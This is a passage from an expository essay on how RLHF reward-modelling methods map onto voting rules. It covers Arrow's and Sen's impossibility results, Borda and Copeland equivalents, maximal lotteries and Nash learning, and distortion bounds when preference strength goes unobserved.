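Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only relative to a chosen measure of similarity, so the developer must still decide when two responses count as close. The guarantee also assumes that preferences vary gradually across the space of responses, so people should split almost evenly between near-identical ones. This assumption can fail. In the first profile of the five-person example, everyone ranks G immediately below R, so G could be a slightly clumsier wording of R. With only R and B in the pool, B would win by three votes to two. Adding G puts R ahead, and halving the weights of R and G does not undo this, because all five people prefer R to G.

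### Whether losing IIA matters

Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, argues that IIA is too strong, though he accepts that it has a compelling purpose, preventing spoilers and vote splitting. He illustrates this purpose with a primary election in which 40 per cent of voters rank Trump, Kasich, Rubio, 25 per cent rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump, and 35 per cent rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio. If the candidate with the most first places wins, Trump wins, although 60 per cent of voters prefer Kasich to him, because Rubio takes first places that would otherwise go to Kasich. Under a rule that satisfies IIA, where voters rank Rubio cannot affect the order of Trump and Kasich.

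But IIA also prevents a rule from using evidence about how strongly people feel. Maskin uses the same rankings as the first profile above, but with 45 and 55 per cent of voters instead of two and three people. The voters who rank R, G, B put G between R and B, which suggests that they see a larger gap between R and B than voters who rank the two next to each other.

He argues for this inference as follows. Suppose that a person's utilities for three options, R, G and B, are 10, 6 and 0, and that an observer doesn't know which option has which utility. If G is in the middle, R and B are 10 apart. If G is at the bottom they are 4 apart, and if G is at the top they are 6 apart. Whatever the three numbers are, the gap is largest when G is in the middle. The inference requires one assumption, that the observer has no reason beforehand to treat the options differently.

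Maskin therefore proposes a modified IIA. The group ranking of two options must be the same in two profiles if, in both, each person ranks the two in the same order and puts the same number of other options between them. The five-person example does not violate this condition. In the second profile three people have moved G between B and R, so the group ranking of R and B may change. The earlier example with Kim, Lee and Max does not violate the condition either.

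Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only continuous rule that satisfies unrestricted domain, modified IIA, equal treatment of voters, equal treatment of options, and two milder requirements. The first is that an option must not fall in the group ranking when a voter ranks it higher. The second is that if several separate groups arrive at the same strict ranking, its top option must also come first when they vote together. An unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit would then be close to the best rule available once Arrow's condition is relaxed.

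Later work qualifies the uniqueness claim. In *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, Barokas and Nitzan (2025) say that the proof relies significantly on an infinitely divisible electorate. They extend the result to finite groups by adding a condition that small changes in preferences should not have large effects. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) proves a version for finitely many voters and more than three options. For exactly three options, Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs rules that meet modified IIA and other sensible criteria but are far from the Borda count, so modified IIA alone does not single out Borda.

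The bigger difficulty is that Maskin's inference may not apply to a pool of sampled responses. It depends on treating the options symmetrically, and a developer often knows that they are not symmetrical. If G is a paraphrase of R, a person who prefers R to B will naturally rank G between them because G is similar to R, so G's position is not evidence of a strong preference for R over B. Modified IIA also does not protect against such paraphrases. Maskin defines a spoiler as an option that changes the order of two others when some voters move it from the bottom of their ranking to the top, but in the first profile G changes the order of R and B without being anyone's first choice.

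IIA also limits what people can gain by misreporting. Suppose the three people in the first profile know how the others will vote. They prefer R to G, but if they claim the opposite, they produce the second profile, and their favourite, B, comes first. Annotators who want to influence a model could do the same by marking down their favoured response's strongest rival whenever it is compared with a weak response. Under a rule that satisfied IIA, people's answers about G could not change the ranking of R and B.

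There is some evidence that the Borda count is fairly stable in ordinary elections. *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (Sana, Wells and colleagues, 2025) removed one candidate at a time from 1,070 Scottish local elections and measured how much the ranking of the remaining candidates changed. It compared Borda with the single transferable vote and three rules that award one point to each voter's top one, two or three candidates. Borda was consistently the most stable and the best at avoiding results that large majorities opposed. However, none of the other four rules ranks candidates by majority contests, and ballots seldom list several near-copies of the same candidate.

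Losing IIA is therefore easiest to defend when the pool contains distinct responses and annotators answer sincerely, because the third option then carries some information about the first two. It is much harder to defend when the sampling procedure determines how many versions of each answer people see.

### One label per pair, and majority labels

Siththaranjan and colleagues' result assumes that the labels reflect how the whole population splits on each pair, but developers often pay for only one judgement per pair. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows that each share $P(y \succ z)$ is then either 0 or 1, so the average win rate on the left of the equation becomes the number of contests a response has won, divided by a constant. The Copeland rule is a voting method that ranks options by the number of majority contests they win.

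A developer with several labels for each pair can get the same effect by replacing them with a single label for the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues report that developers do this in many prominent deployments and treat the minority labels as noise. Xiao and colleagues prove that fitting unrestricted scores to majority labels satisfies unanimity and ranks a Condorcet winner first whenever one exists. If the majority preferences form a consistent ranking, the fit reproduces it.

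In the five-person example, B wins both of its majority contests in each profile, so it comes first both times and the reversal disappears. IIA still fails in other cases. On Condorcet's rankings, A, B and C each win one contest, so they tie. When Kim, Lee and Max change their minds about B as described earlier, B wins two contests, C wins one and A wins none. C has again moved above A, although nobody has changed their view of A against C.

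The Copeland rule also discards the size of each majority. R's five-to-none win over G counts as much as B's three-to-two win over R. A response that 51 per cent of people slightly prefer to everything else will come first, even if the other 49 per cent would accept almost any other response. The standard fit gives large majorities more influence, but as a result it sometimes ranks a Condorcet winner below another response.

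Xiao and colleagues suggest that collecting only one label per pair helps to explain why RLHF has worked well despite its theoretical failures. But their proof concerns the labels in the dataset, and a single label is a poor guide to what most of the population thinks. If one of the five people is chosen at random to compare R with B, the label has a 40 per cent chance of favouring R. They also show that with one label per pair the fit can violate unanimity. If the only three labels favour A over B, B over C and C over A, then every label comparing A and B favours A, yet the fit gives all three options the same score.

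Xiao and colleagues cite OpenAI's practice, described in 2022, of asking a labeller to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt. If only one person ranks the responses to a prompt, fitting unconstrained scores to them reproduces that person's ranking. That person is then a dictator in Arrow's sense on that prompt, and a different labeller may be the dictator on the next one.

These results are less clear-cut for a real reward model, because it does not treat each prompt separately. Suppose a thousand similar prompts each raise the same disagreement, a different person labels each one, and the labels split 600 to 400. A network that treats the prompts as alike will fit the average of those labels, as in the population case, and move back towards the Borda count. The voting rule that describes the result therefore depends partly on which prompts the network has learned to treat as similar.

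### Reversing a unanimous preference

The Bradley–Terry fit satisfies unanimity, as in the earlier three-person case, if the reward model can give each response any score. But a real reward model has to compute scores from features of the text so that it can score new responses, and with this restriction its scores can contradict a preference that everyone shares.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that a linear reward model can score one response above another even when everyone prefers the other. Such a model scores a response by multiplying each of a fixed list of features by a learned weight and adding up the results. Developers can build one by training only a final layer on top of a language model's internal representation of the response. With the Bradley–Terry loss, and a wide range of other convex losses, there are preferences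 on which the fitted model reverses a unanimous comparison in this way.

A simplified version of their example needs two features and three people. Two of the people value both features equally. The third dislikes the first feature and does not care about the second. The developer starts with three responses:

| Response | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 |
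| c | 0 | 0 |

The first two people rank the alternatives a, b, c and the third ranks them c, b, a, so every pair splits two to one. The best-fitting scores therefore put a about 0.47 points above b, and b the same distance above c. Only a weight of 0.47 on the first feature and zero on the second produces these scores. The second feature matters a great deal to two of the three people, but the fitted model gives it no weight because the first feature already explains every comparison.

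We now add a near-copy of each response. The copy of c has very slightly less of the first feature and gains twice that amount of the second. All three people prefer this copy to c, because the first two gain more from the second feature than they lose on the first, and the third prefers less of the first. The fitted model gives the copy a lower score than c, because it has learned to reward the first feature and ignore the second.

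The unanimous comparison pulls the weights only weakly in the right direction, because the two responses are so close together that their scores barely differ whatever the weights are. The penalty stays near 0.69 whether or not the model ranks them correctly. The disputed comparisons involve much larger differences, and each now appears four times because every response has a copy. If the copies are close enough to the originals, the disputed comparisons determine the weights.

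Hollender and Kraiczy compare this to a limited budget, and show that the same thing can happen with a single annotator. Suppose one person puts a weight of 0.1 on the first feature and 1 on the second, and the developer limits the size of the model's weights. The person compares three responses with features (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.01, 0.01), and prefers the third to the second. Two of the three comparisons involve a large difference in the first feature, so the fitted model puts nearly all of its limited weight on that feature and ranks the third response below the second. When several people disagree, their conflicting labels penalise large scores, which creates a similar limit even if the developer sets none.

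The failure therefore comes from fitting many comparisons with a few shared weights. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail with more flexible models, including when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitably bounded weights. For polynomials they need only three people and two features, and for quadratic rewards the construction uses eight responses. In each case they fix the size of the model first and then construct preferences for which it violates unanimity. Their results do not show how often a large reward model reverses unanimous preferences on real data.

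Complete agreement is rare among many annotators, so the Pareto condition may matter little in practice when there are many of them. It matters more in the application Hollender and Kraiczy have in mind, where developers train a model on a written list of principles and each principle is treated as a voter. With only a few principles, agreement is common. If the learned rule violates the condition, a response can then receive a higher reward than another even though it is both less helpful and more toxic.

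Ge and colleagues first considered replacing individual labels with majority labels, as in the Copeland approach. With linear models, this guarantees agreement with a consistent majority ranking if some linear reward can produce that ranking. It does not guarantee unanimity, and they proved that no linear rule using only the direction of each majority can. They then designed a rule that fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the responses that a linear reward could place there without reversing any unanimous preference, and chooses the one with the most majority wins. This rule guarantees both unanimity and this agreement with the majority, assuming a linear reward can represent each person's ranking.

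Hollender and Kraiczy keep the ordinary loss and change the data. If the comparisons point in every direction in feature space equally often, and the two responses in each comparison are the same distance apart, then no direction can use up the budget at the expense of the others. Under some further assumptions, a linear reward then satisfies unanimity for all comparisons, including those the annotators never made. It can still contradict a consistent majority ranking. The condition on the data is also hard to meet with text, because a developer can choose which responses to compare but has much less control over where they lie in feature space.

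The third repair measures how far a reward model must depart from linearity to satisfy both unanimity and the majority condition. If three responses have a single feature equal to 0, 1 and 2, a linear reward can produce only two of the six strict rankings, because the score must either rise or fall with the feature. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) adds a separate adjustment to each response's score and computes the smallest total adjustment that satisfies both conditions. If the majorities form a cycle, the method drops some majority comparisons but keeps all the unanimous ones. It requires no assumption about whether people's rankings are linear or how the developer collected the comparisons.

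However, the adjustments exist only for responses in the dataset, so a new response relies on the linear part. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore propose a second method that also penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong. On a dataset with labels from individual annotators, this method produced 16.12 per cent fewer violations than a linear Bradley–Terry model.

A linear reward model that fails unanimity escapes Arrow's theorem in the same way as a rule that lists options alphabetically, which also fails unanimity. The model lets the developer score responses that nobody has judged, which is valuable but unrelated to settling disagreements between people.

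### A mix of responses instead of a ranking

All the methods described so far give each response a single score and so satisfy social ordering. But a language model does not need to rank its responses, because it samples them from a probability distribution. Some researchers have therefore proposed giving up the collective ranking and choosing the probabilities directly from the pairwise majorities.

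The voting rule behind this idea is the *maximal lottery*. Write $M(y,z)$ for the majority margin, the number of people who prefer $y$ to $z$ minus the number who prefer $z$ to $y$. A lottery $p$ assigns a probability to each response, and it is maximal if

$$\sum_{y}\sum_{z} p(y)\,q(z)\,M(y,z) \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every other lottery } q.$$

A lottery $p$ is maximal if, when we draw one response from $p$ and another from any other lottery, the first has a majority margin of at least zero over the second on average. At least one such lottery always exists. If one response beats all the others in majority votes, the maximal lottery chooses it with certainty, so it chooses B in both profiles of the five-person example. On Condorcet's rankings, it gives A, B and C a probability of one third each.

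In the earlier example with 23 voters, where three voting rules chose three different winners, the cycle is uneven. A beats B by one vote, B beats C by three, and C beats A by seven. In a three-way cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so the maximal lottery chooses A with probability 3/11, B with 7/11 and C with 1/11. C is the Borda winner, so an unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit would score it highest, but the maximal lottery would choose it about 9 per cent of the time.

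*Nash learning from human feedback* applies the same idea to a language model. The developer trains a preference model that takes two responses and predicts what share of people would prefer the first. Unlike a single score, these predictions can form a cycle. The language model then trains against versions of itself to produce responses that people prefer at least half the time against any opponent. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this method and its variants approximate maximal lotteries. The match is exact for a fixed prompt with finitely many responses, if training does not penalize moving away from the original model. Halpern and colleagues add that maximal lotteries have the best possible worst-case guarantee on welfare when each annotator supplies one comparison.

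Maura-Rivero and colleagues also describe maximal lotteries as independent of irrelevant alternatives in a probabilistic sense, and as the only probabilistic rule that meets suitably revised versions of the main requirements of Arrow's theorem. Under the revised independence condition, if A and C are the only responses available, the choice between them depends only on how people compare A with C. But when B is available too, the relative frequency of A and C can depend on B. In the 23-voter example, A is three times as likely as C because B's margin over C is three times A's margin over B, and the margin between A and C does not enter into that ratio.

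Maximal lotteries can also give a minority's preferred response zero probability. If 60 per cent of people prefer one of two responses, the maximal lottery always produces that response. It mixes responses only when majorities form a cycle or tie. Xiao and colleagues propose a condition called preference matching, under which the model would give the two responses 60 and 40 per cent of the time. Standard reward modelling satisfies this condition whenever one set of Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce all the shares, but training hard towards high reward undoes this, as in the earlier 70–30 example.

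Near-copies are a problem here too. Halpern and colleagues note that adding a near-copy of a response can change the lottery however close it is to the original, although adding an exact copy does no harm. If two almost identical answers beat every other answer and 51 per cent of people prefer the wording of the first, the first gets all the probability.

The table sets out the Arrow condition that each method can fail, together with what a developer gains and loses by using it.

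| Training objective | Closest voting rule | Fails | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry with free scores, all labels | Borda count | IIA | Respects unanimity and takes account of the size of majorities | A majority's first choice can lose, and near-copies change the result |
| The same with distinctiveness weights | Weighted Borda count | IIA | Near-copies have little effect if preferences vary gradually | The developer must define similarity |
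| Bradley–Terry with free scores, majority labels | Copeland rule | IIA | Puts a Condorcet winner first | A narrow majority counts as much as a unanimous one |
| Bradley–Terry with a linear reward | None in general | IIA and unanimity | Can score unseen responses | Can reverse a preference that everyone shares |
| Linear ranking that protects unanimous pairs | Modified Copeland rule | IIA | Respects unanimity and any consistent majority ranking that a linear reward can produce | Assumes that each person's ranking is linear |
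| Nash learning from human feedback | Maximal lottery | Social ordering | Represents majority cycles and chooses a Condorcet winner | Gives no ranking, and a minority may get nothing |

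## Strength of preference: what it adds and where a learned score gets it

Every method in the table uses only which response people prefer and how many of them prefer it. Muehlhauser argued that a rule that also used the strength of people's preferences could meet all of Arrow's conditions. Amartya Sen had already found in 1970 that strength of preference does not help unless the rule can also compare one person's preferences with another's.

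### Utilities without a common scale

Sen replaced each person's ranking with a utility function, which gives every option a number. A profile becomes a list of utility functions, one for each person, and a *social welfare functional* is a rule that turns such a profile into one ranking for the group. The numbers still determine each person's ranking, but the rule can also use the sizes of the gaps between them. Arrow's conditions carry over with small changes. IIA now requires the group ranking of two options to depend only on the utilities people give those two.

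Some features of utility numbers are arbitrary, just as 20 degrees Celsius and 68 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. Suppose Kim's utilities for A, B and C are 10, 6 and 0. If only the relative sizes of the gaps matter, then 105, 103 and 100 describe Kim equally well, because the gap between A and B is still two thirds of the gap between B and C. Economists call such utilities cardinal. We can multiply them all by the same positive number and add the same constant to each without changing their meaning.

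A rule should not respond to meaningless features of its input. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, describe the standard way to express this, which they call information invariance. We first list the changes to people's utilities that leave the information intact, and then require the group ranking to stay the same under all of them. The list depends on what we think utilities measure. If only the order matters, we may change the numbers in any way that preserves each person's order, which is Arrow's original setting. If utilities are cardinal but nobody can compare them between people, each person $i$ gets a separate multiplier and a separate constant:

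$$U_i \;\longrightarrow\; a_i\,U_i + b_i, \qquad a_i > 0.$$

If we can also compare utilities between people, everyone must share the same multiplier and the same constant.

Adding up utilities fails the test when each person's utilities can be multiplied by a different number. Suppose Kim gives A a utility of 10 and B a utility of 0, while Lee gives A 0 and B 1. The sum favours A by 10 to 1. If we divide Kim's numbers by ten and multiply Lee's by ten, the sum favours B by 10 to 1. If Kim's units and Lee's are unrelated, both profiles describe the same preferences, so the group ranking should not change.

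Sen proved that Arrow's conclusion still holds in this setting. With at least three options, a social welfare functional must have a dictator if it satisfies unrestricted domain, social ordering, unanimity and IIA, and if rescaling each person's utilities separately doesn't change its output.

The proof reduces the problem to Arrow's theorem. Suppose each person ranks A and B in the same order in both of two profiles. Kim's utilities for A and B might be 10 and 0 in the first profile, and 3 and 2 in the second. Dividing Kim's first pair by ten and adding two gives the second pair. We can do this for everyone, using a different multiplier and constant for each person, because any two numbers can be stretched and shifted into any other two in the same order. By information invariance, this rescaling does not change the group ranking. Everyone's utilities for A and B now match those in the second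 profile, so by IIA the group must rank A and B the same way in both profiles. The group ranking of A and B therefore depends only on how each person ranks them. The same holds for every other pair, so the functional uses only rankings, and Arrow's theorem applies to it.

IIA excludes cardinal information because expressing it takes at least three options. "Kim's preference for A over B is two thirds as strong as her preference for B over C" is meaningful, but it mentions C, which IIA excludes from the comparison between A and B. Maskin's modified IIA lets a little of this information back in by allowing a rule to count the options that a person places between A and B.

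It is tempting to avoid the problem by giving everyone the same range. Suppose we rescale each person's utilities so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1, and then add. The starting units no longer matter, so the rule satisfies information invariance. But it violates IIA:

| | A | B | C | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1, 0.5, 0 |
| Lee, first profile | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0, 1, 0.33 |
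| Lee, second profile | 0 | 3 | 12 | 0, 0.25, 1 |

In the first profile, B beats A by 1.5 to 1. In the second, Lee values C much more, so rescaling moves Lee's other utilities closer together, and A beats B by 1 to 0.75. Before rescaling, each person's utilities for A and B are the same in both profiles.

A shared scale can be enough to escape Arrow's theorem even without any information about strength of preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rule called median grading, in which each person gives every option a grade such as "good", "acceptable" or "poor", and the group ranks the options by their median grades. With an odd number of people, this rule meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. The grades do not show how much better "good" is than "acceptable", but they must mean the same thing whoever awards them. Michael Morreau showed in 2016 that if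 people may have very different thresholds for awarding a grade, grades contain no more information than rankings, and a close relative of Arrow's impossibility returns. The weak point in Muehlhauser's argument is therefore the lack of a shared scale rather than his claim that the brain encodes preferences cardinally, since Sen's theorem still produces a dictator when everyone has a cardinal utility function.

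### Kalai and Schmeidler's theorem

*A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* used a later theorem to attack Muehlhauser's argument. The economist Paul Samuelson had conjectured that Arrow's impossibility extends to cardinal preferences, and Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler proved it in 1977. As the post and its commenters describe the theorem, it concerns deterministic procedures for combining people's utility functions when we know each function only up to a multiplier and a constant. No such procedure can satisfy a cardinal version of IIA, an added continuity condition, and the rest of Arrow's conditions. The cardinal version of IIA requires the result for some of the options to stay the same if we ignore the others. Continuity requires that a small change in people's preferences not make the collective result jump.

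The post confused two conditions that are both called continuity. It concluded that an AI could escape only by modelling human preferences without a continuity axiom, and that this ruled out the standard utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Their axiom concerns one person's preferences between gambles, while Kalai and Schmeidler's condition concerns the procedure that combines different people's preferences. An AI could therefore accept the axiom for every individual and still use a discontinuous procedure to combine their preferences. But a discontinuous procedure wouldn't be enough to escape if the group ranking of each pair must still satisfy IIA, because Sen's argument doesn't use continuity.

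Yudkowsky's question about adding up everyone's utility functions led to a more effective reply to the post. A commenter, Qiaochu_Yuan, pointed out that the theorem does not cover this procedure. Kalai and Schmeidler treat two utility functions as the same if they differ only by a multiplier and a constant, whereas Yudkowsky assumed that each person has one utility function with a fixed scale. On that assumption, the sum meets all of Arrow's conditions. The totals for A and B depend only on people's utilities for A and B, an option that everyone prefers gets the higher total, and no one person prevails in every profile. The post's author accepted the correction.

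Adding utilities after normalising them does fall under the theorem. Qiaochu_Yuan and another commenter, Nisan, both traced its failure to the cardinal version of IIA, because leaving out someone's best or worst option changes the scale for all their other options, as in the example with Kim and Lee. Qiaochu_Yuan also doubted whether Kalai and Schmeidler had chosen the right notion of continuity. Their definition places a completely indifferent person far from everyone else, including people with very faint preferences.

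The commenters were right that the theorem does not apply to a sum of utilities with given scales. Qiaochu_Yuan and gwern also pointed out that such a sum is vulnerable to "utility monsters", people whose utilities are so large that they outweigh everyone else's. gwern added that people would have an incentive to become one, much as they do to stuff ballot boxes. In reply to the post, jacobt proposed fixing "some arbitrary number for each person's weight" in advance. This satisfies Arrow's conditions, but anyone with a small weight could reasonably object.

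All of this assumes that the rule has utilities to add. A developer who wants to defend a reward model this way must first explain how utilities get into it, because annotators normally report only which of two responses they prefer.

### How disagreement becomes weak preference

The gaps between a reward model's scores vary in size. Their sizes come from the Bradley–Terry formula, which assumes a fixed relationship between how often people choose one response over another and how much better it is.

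This link might be reasonable for one person who answers the same question many times and sometimes makes mistakes. People make more mistakes when two options are close, so the error rate indicates how close they are. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) note in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that with enough answers from one such person, the Bradley–Terry fit would recover that person's utilities up to a constant. But the answers in a typical dataset come from many people, so an even split between two groups with strong and opposite preferences looks the same as general indifference.

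The following example shows how far wrong this can go. Suppose that 70 per cent of people prefer response $y$ to response $y'$ by 1 unit of utility, and 30 per cent prefer $y'$ by 5 units. Assume for now that a unit means the same for everyone, and that each person chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula with their own utilities. People in the larger group choose $y$ about 73.1 per cent of the time, and people in the smaller group choose it about 0.7 per cent of the time. The share of all comparisons that $y$ wins is

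$$0.7\,\sigma(1) + 0.3\,\sigma(-5) \;\approx\; 0.512 + 0.002 \;=\; 0.514.$$

The fitted reward model therefore puts $y$ about 0.055 points ahead. But the average difference in utility is

$$0.7 \times 1 \;-\; 0.3 \times 5 \;=\; -0.8,$$

so on average people are better off with $y'$, and by a much larger amount. A population in which every single person prefers $y$ by 0.055 would produce the same win rate of 0.514. More comparisons of these two responses would not help, because the two populations would still produce the same share of wins.

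The error arises because the logistic function flattens out. A preference of 1 unit moves the probability of choosing a response from 50 to 73 per cent, and a preference of 5 units moves it to 99.3 per cent, so a preference five times as strong has only about 2.1 times the effect on the win rate. If annotators never made mistakes, strength would have no effect. In this example, $y$ would then win exactly 70 per cent of comparisons and lead by 0.85 points, whether the minority's preference was 5 units or 500.

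Halpern and colleagues state the general result that, unless choice probabilities are linear in utility differences, two populations can produce identical win rates but have different average utilities, even when there are only two responses. Gölz and colleagues describe an earlier voting model in which this relationship is linear. Each person votes for one option, with a probability equal to their utility for it, so an option's share of the vote is an unbiased estimate of its average utility. But this requires people to vote quite often for options they like less, in exact proportion to their utilities, and there is little reason to expect annotators to do that.

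Choice frequencies can also mislead when nearly everyone agrees. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare two pairs of responses. In one, the worse response contains an obvious spelling mistake, and in the other it contains dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the better response in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally important. They add that with only one label per pair, there is no frequency to estimate.

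A fitted reward contains cardinal information in the sense that the sizes of the gaps between its scores affect training. But those sizes come from the Bradley–Terry assumption, and the annotators' answers do not test whether they match the strength of people's preferences. A developer therefore cannot use the gaps to show that the system has taken account of how much people care.

### How much welfare a rule can lose

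The 70–30 example shows that a reward model can choose the wrong response, but not how bad the choice can get. Gölz and colleagues measure this with a quantity called *distortion*, which they adapt from voting theory. They compare the average utility that a method achieves with the highest average utility that any method could have achieved if it had known everyone's utilities:

$$\text{distortion} \;=\; \text{the largest possible value of}\;\; \frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility that the method achieves}}.$$

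Distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all populations. The number of people giving comparisons grows without limit, so the ratio excludes ordinary sampling error. A distortion of 2 means that in the worst case people get half the utility they could have had.

The result assumes that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that each person chooses $y$ over $y'$ with probability $\sigma\big(\eta\,(u(y)-u(y'))\big)$, where $u$ is that person's utility function and the constant $\eta$ sets how reliably people choose what they prefer. The analysis also treats each prompt separately and lets every response have its own score, so it leaves out errors from generalising.

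Under these assumptions, when each person gives one comparison and there are many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}},$$

which is close to $\eta/2$ when $\eta$ is large. Nash learning from human feedback, which chooses a mix of responses instead of a ranking, achieves exactly this value. Bradley–Terry learning does worse. If training can move as far as it likes from the original model, it chooses the Borda winner, and its distortion is at most the square of that expression. For large $\eta$, its distortion is also at least about $\eta$, or twice the unavoidable amount.

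| $\eta$ | How often people choose a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for Bradley–Terry learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The distortion gets worse as people become more reliable. Their mistakes are the only evidence in the data of how strong their preferences are, and more reliable people make fewer mistakes.

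To prove that some loss is unavoidable, Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which every response wins half of its comparisons. With $\eta = 5$, this happens if about 20 per cent of people assign a utility of 1 to one response, a, and 0 to every other response, while the other 80 per cent assign 0 to a and 0.1 to every other response. The small group nearly always chooses a, but the large group chooses the other response only 62 per cent of the time, so a wins about half of its comparisons overall. The average utility of a is about 0.20, and that of any other response is about 0.08. But because every pair splits evenly, no method can tell from the comparisons which response is a. A method can only guess, and with many responses it will almost always miss a.

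The 70–30 example is a milder case of the same problem, with $\eta = 5$ and a utility gap of 0.2 for the 70 per cent who prefer $y$ and 1 for the 30 per cent who prefer $y'$. If each person's less preferred response has a utility of 0, the average is 0.14 for $y$ and 0.30 for $y'$, so choosing $y$ loses more than half of the available utility. Nash learning also chooses $y$, because $y$ wins 51.4 per cent of comparisons and a maximal lottery then selects it with certainty. Nash learning's guarantee is the best possible for this kind of data, but it can still choose a response with lower average utility.

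The difference between the two methods grows when training has to stay close to the original model, as it does in practice. Nash learning keeps the same guarantee, measured against the best model within the same distance of the original. The distortion of Bradley–Terry learning can grow exponentially with $\eta$. If the developer chooses the two responses in each pair jointly instead of drawing them independently, the distortion may be unbounded.

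The exponential case arises when annotators see different responses from the ones the model produces. Suppose a large majority likes response c best, likes a slightly and does not like b at all, while a tiny minority likes only b. Nearly all comparisons involving a or b are against c. The majority almost always chooses c, but the minority reliably chooses b, and this can be enough for b to beat c slightly more often than a does. The reward model then scores b above a, though still below c. This does harm if the original model almost never produces c and the penalty for moving away from that model prevents training from making c more likely. Training can then only shift probability between a and b, and it shifts nearly all of it to b, which only the tiny minority wants. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether the exponential loss can occur when the compared responses come from the original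 model itself, so the result does not show that ordinary RLHF loses this much.

The bounds without the penalty also apply to leaderboards. Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous language models, fits Bradley–Terry scores to users' choices and ranks the models by those scores. Gölz and colleagues point out that the top model could therefore give users much less utility on average than another model on the list. The site also shows new and highly ranked models more often, which concerns them because the ranking depends on which pairs people see.

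All of these figures describe deliberately constructed worst cases, not how much utility a typical reward model loses on typical disagreements. Finding the typical loss would require measuring people's utilities, which pairwise choices don't do.

### Asking each person for more

Asking each annotator more questions is not enough to make up for the missing information. Gölz and colleagues extend their lower bound to people who answer two or more comparisons. The bound holds for any rule, including the Borda count and maximal lotteries, that gives a response no more than an equal share of the probability when that response loses every majority contest. A rule can do better only if it uses the fact that several answers came from the same person, but the usual data format does not identify the annotator.

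In the 70–30 example, suppose each person compares $y$ and $y'$ twice, and their mistakes on the two occasions are independent. In the divided population, about 72 per cent of people give the same answer both times, because most have a clear preference. In the population where everyone prefers $y$ by 0.055, only about 50 per cent do. The two populations have the same win rate, but the second answer distinguishes them. If people remember their first answer and repeat it, their mistakes are not independent and the second answer adds no information.

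Halpern and colleagues describe two results that rely on asking people different questions instead of repeating the same one. Both assume that a person's utility for a response is a weighted sum of its features, with weights that vary between people. One also assumes Bradley–Terry choices, and the other assumes that people never make mistakes. In both, one comparison per person is not enough to distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Two comparisons per person are enough to identify how types of people are distributed in the population, if some further structural conditions hold.

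Knowing this distribution would also let a developer pursue goals other than the highest average. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the population 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but the first response scores higher under a rule that multiplies utilities instead of adding them. Richer data does not determine which goal to pursue, so the developer still has to choose.

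If people never make mistakes, complete data on a person's choices reveals the direction of that person's weights but not their overall size, because multiplying all the weights by ten would not change any of the choices. The developer has to set the size by assumption. If people instead choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, larger weights produce fewer mistakes, so the size can be estimated from the data. But someone who makes few mistakes because they are careful will then be scored as having strong preferences.

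A developer can also show each annotator three responses and ask for the best. The answer gives two comparisons by the same person, since the chosen response beats both others. Halpern and colleagues report that answers to such questions can identify essentially the whole distribution of utilities in one family of models, again under structural conditions. They also mention response times, which a developer can record without asking anything more. The idea is that people decide quickly when their preference is strong and slowly when the options are close. To use response times, a developer must assume a known relation between time and strength, and must separate hesitation from the effects of slow reading, long responses and distraction.

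Whitfill and Slocum ask about strength directly. They first show that no training method that uses only comparisons between responses can always select the most preferred language model. Suppose two models differ on two prompts, and each is better on one of them. One developer might care more about the first prompt and another about the second, although both agree on which response is better in each case. The two developers would provide identical comparison data, so any method would select the same model for both, which would be the wrong one for one developer.

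Whitfill and Slocum say explicitly that they are trying to satisfy a single preference, the developer's. Their result therefore shows that comparison data have a gap even before anyone combines different people's views.

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. The reward model then fits these amounts by minimising the squared error, so for a single pair the fitted gap is the average of the stated amounts. In the 70–30 example, if people stated their true gaps, the average would be −0.8 and $y'$ would score higher. Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with enough data, this method always selects the most preferred model. The proof assumes that the stated amounts are accurate and that an extra dollar is worth the same to a person however much they have already spent. Nobody in the study actually paid, but Whitfill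 and Slocum cite evidence that real and hypothetical payments usually give fairly similar answers.

Five hired annotators provided more than 25,000 judgements and said that each took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than a plain choice. In one experiment, two versions of a model differed on only three prompts, so annotators could also say which version they preferred overall. A method trained on the amounts favoured the preferred version in 90 per cent of 401 cases, compared with 83 per cent for direct preference optimisation, which was trained on the choices alone. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 92 and 33 per cent.

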